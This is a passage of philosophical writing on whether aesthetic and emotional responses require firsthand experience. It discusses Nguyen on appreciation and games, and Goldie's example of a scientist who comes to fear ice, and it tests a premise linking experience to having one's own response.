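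The account also explains why a friend's disagreement can make us doubt our opinion but shouldn't simply replace it. Suppose Nguyen finds a rap album dull and a musical friend tells him that he has missed its subtle rhythms. Her comment gives him a reason to listen again and so engage more with the album. He would lose that reason if he just adopted her opinion.

Nguyen says he used to live happily on fast food and frozen dinners. Then he travelled with a friend who introduced him to more interesting cooking, and when he came home, the local burgers no longer appealed to him. He liked far fewer foods than before, but he thought his eating had improved because he had learned to taste more in what he ate.

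One could accept that appreciation is the point and still doubt the comparison with games. The position of a marathon's finish line is arbitrary, but someone who listens hard to a string quartet seems to want to hear what is in the music, and needn't adopt that aim for the sake of anything else. Nguyen has since taken the comparison further, suggesting in *Art as a Shelter from Science* that aesthetic properties are partly products of the rules we follow, much as the goal of a game is.

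Whichever view is right, Nguyen's account gives premise 5 less support than it might appear to. He values working things out, and although he includes feelings in the process, his reason for avoiding the taxi would also apply to activities in which feelings hardly matter. He says the same about guessing the culprit in a detective novel. If working out a response is enough to make it one's own, then the chess program's moves are its own too. Brandon, by contrast, has the experiences, perhaps very vivid ones, but there is still a clear sense in which his judgements aren't his own.

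### The scientist on the ice

In *Emotions, feelings and intentionality* (2002), the British philosopher Peter Goldie adapts the story of Mary to emotion. His scientist, Irene, knows every fact about ice, including how dangerous it is to walk on, but she has never been afraid of it. She comes to fear it after she slips and falls on it one day.

Goldie thinks that Irene has come to think of the ice in a new way. He distinguishes bodily feelings, such as a pounding heart, which are about the state of one's body, from *feelings towards*, which are about things in the world. Irene's fear is a feeling towards the ice. On his view, it has changed how she thinks of the danger, rather than just adding a shiver to the same neutral thought.

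Irene, who lacked a reaction, is closer to the argument about response than Mary, who lacked the experience of a colour. But it's easy to overstate what Irene lacked, since even before her fall she could have worn spiked boots, scattered salt on her path and gone the long way round the pond. She knew that the ice could break her leg, and she presumably cared about her leg. These precautions look like a response to the ice, based on the danger it posed to her.

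The fall probably made her caution quicker and harder to ignore. It also gave her bruises, a memory of losing her balance, and practice in noticing the shine on a pavement, any of which could have made her more careful. We can partly separate these possible causes by imagining that, instead of falling, she was terrified by a film of someone else falling. If she then walked just as carefully, fear would have been enough to make her careful without the bruises. But fear includes processes in the brain and body as well as a feeling, and the film would change all of them together.

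The feeling also doesn't always make her a better judge of ice. After a bad fall, she might refuse to cross a pavement she knows is dry and safe. Her fear would be her own response in the sense that her history produced it, but she would judge the pavement better by relying on what she knows.

### Predicting, justifying and having a response

The traveller didn't need to taste durian to predict whether she would like it or to justify ordering it. The survey of people with similar tastes gave her a good reason to choose it. If Budd is right, a trustworthy critic can also justify someone in believing that a film is good. Very specific judgements may be an exception. Johnston thinks that only feeling reveals the exact way in which one face or one song is appealing, and if he is right, no survey could justify an opinion about that.

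Having a response is different when the response is itself an experience. Enjoying a taste is an experience, so nobody can enjoy the taste of durian without tasting something. The same is true of being moved by a symphony, and of fearing the ice if fear has to be felt. If a woman says that a film she hasn't seen moved her to tears, the problem is that her claim is false, not that she lacks evidence for it.

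Premise 5 is true of responses of this kind, but only trivially, because it amounts to the claim that people can't have an experience without having an experience. Wanting durian, ordering it, recommending a film and keeping off the ice aren't obviously responses of this kind. The traveller wanted durian before she had tasted any, and Irene could keep off the ice before she feared it.

A defender of premise 5 can point out that experience came into these cases earlier. The people in the survey had tasted durian, and the traveller's pleasure in other foods gave her scale its meaning. Without those experiences, the 7 wouldn't be a forecast of enjoyment. This is a fair description of how people choose their food, and it fits the claim that humans use experience to form their responses.

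It doesn't show that every agent would have to choose that way. Agent A, which scored fruits by their effects on its body, could refuse a fruit it had never eaten because a hundred agents with similar bodies had recorded gut damage from it. Like the traveller, it would be inferring its own case from others like itself. If her order is her own response and its refusal isn't, the difference would have to lie in something about her other than the forecast, such as the fact that she might enjoy her breakfast.
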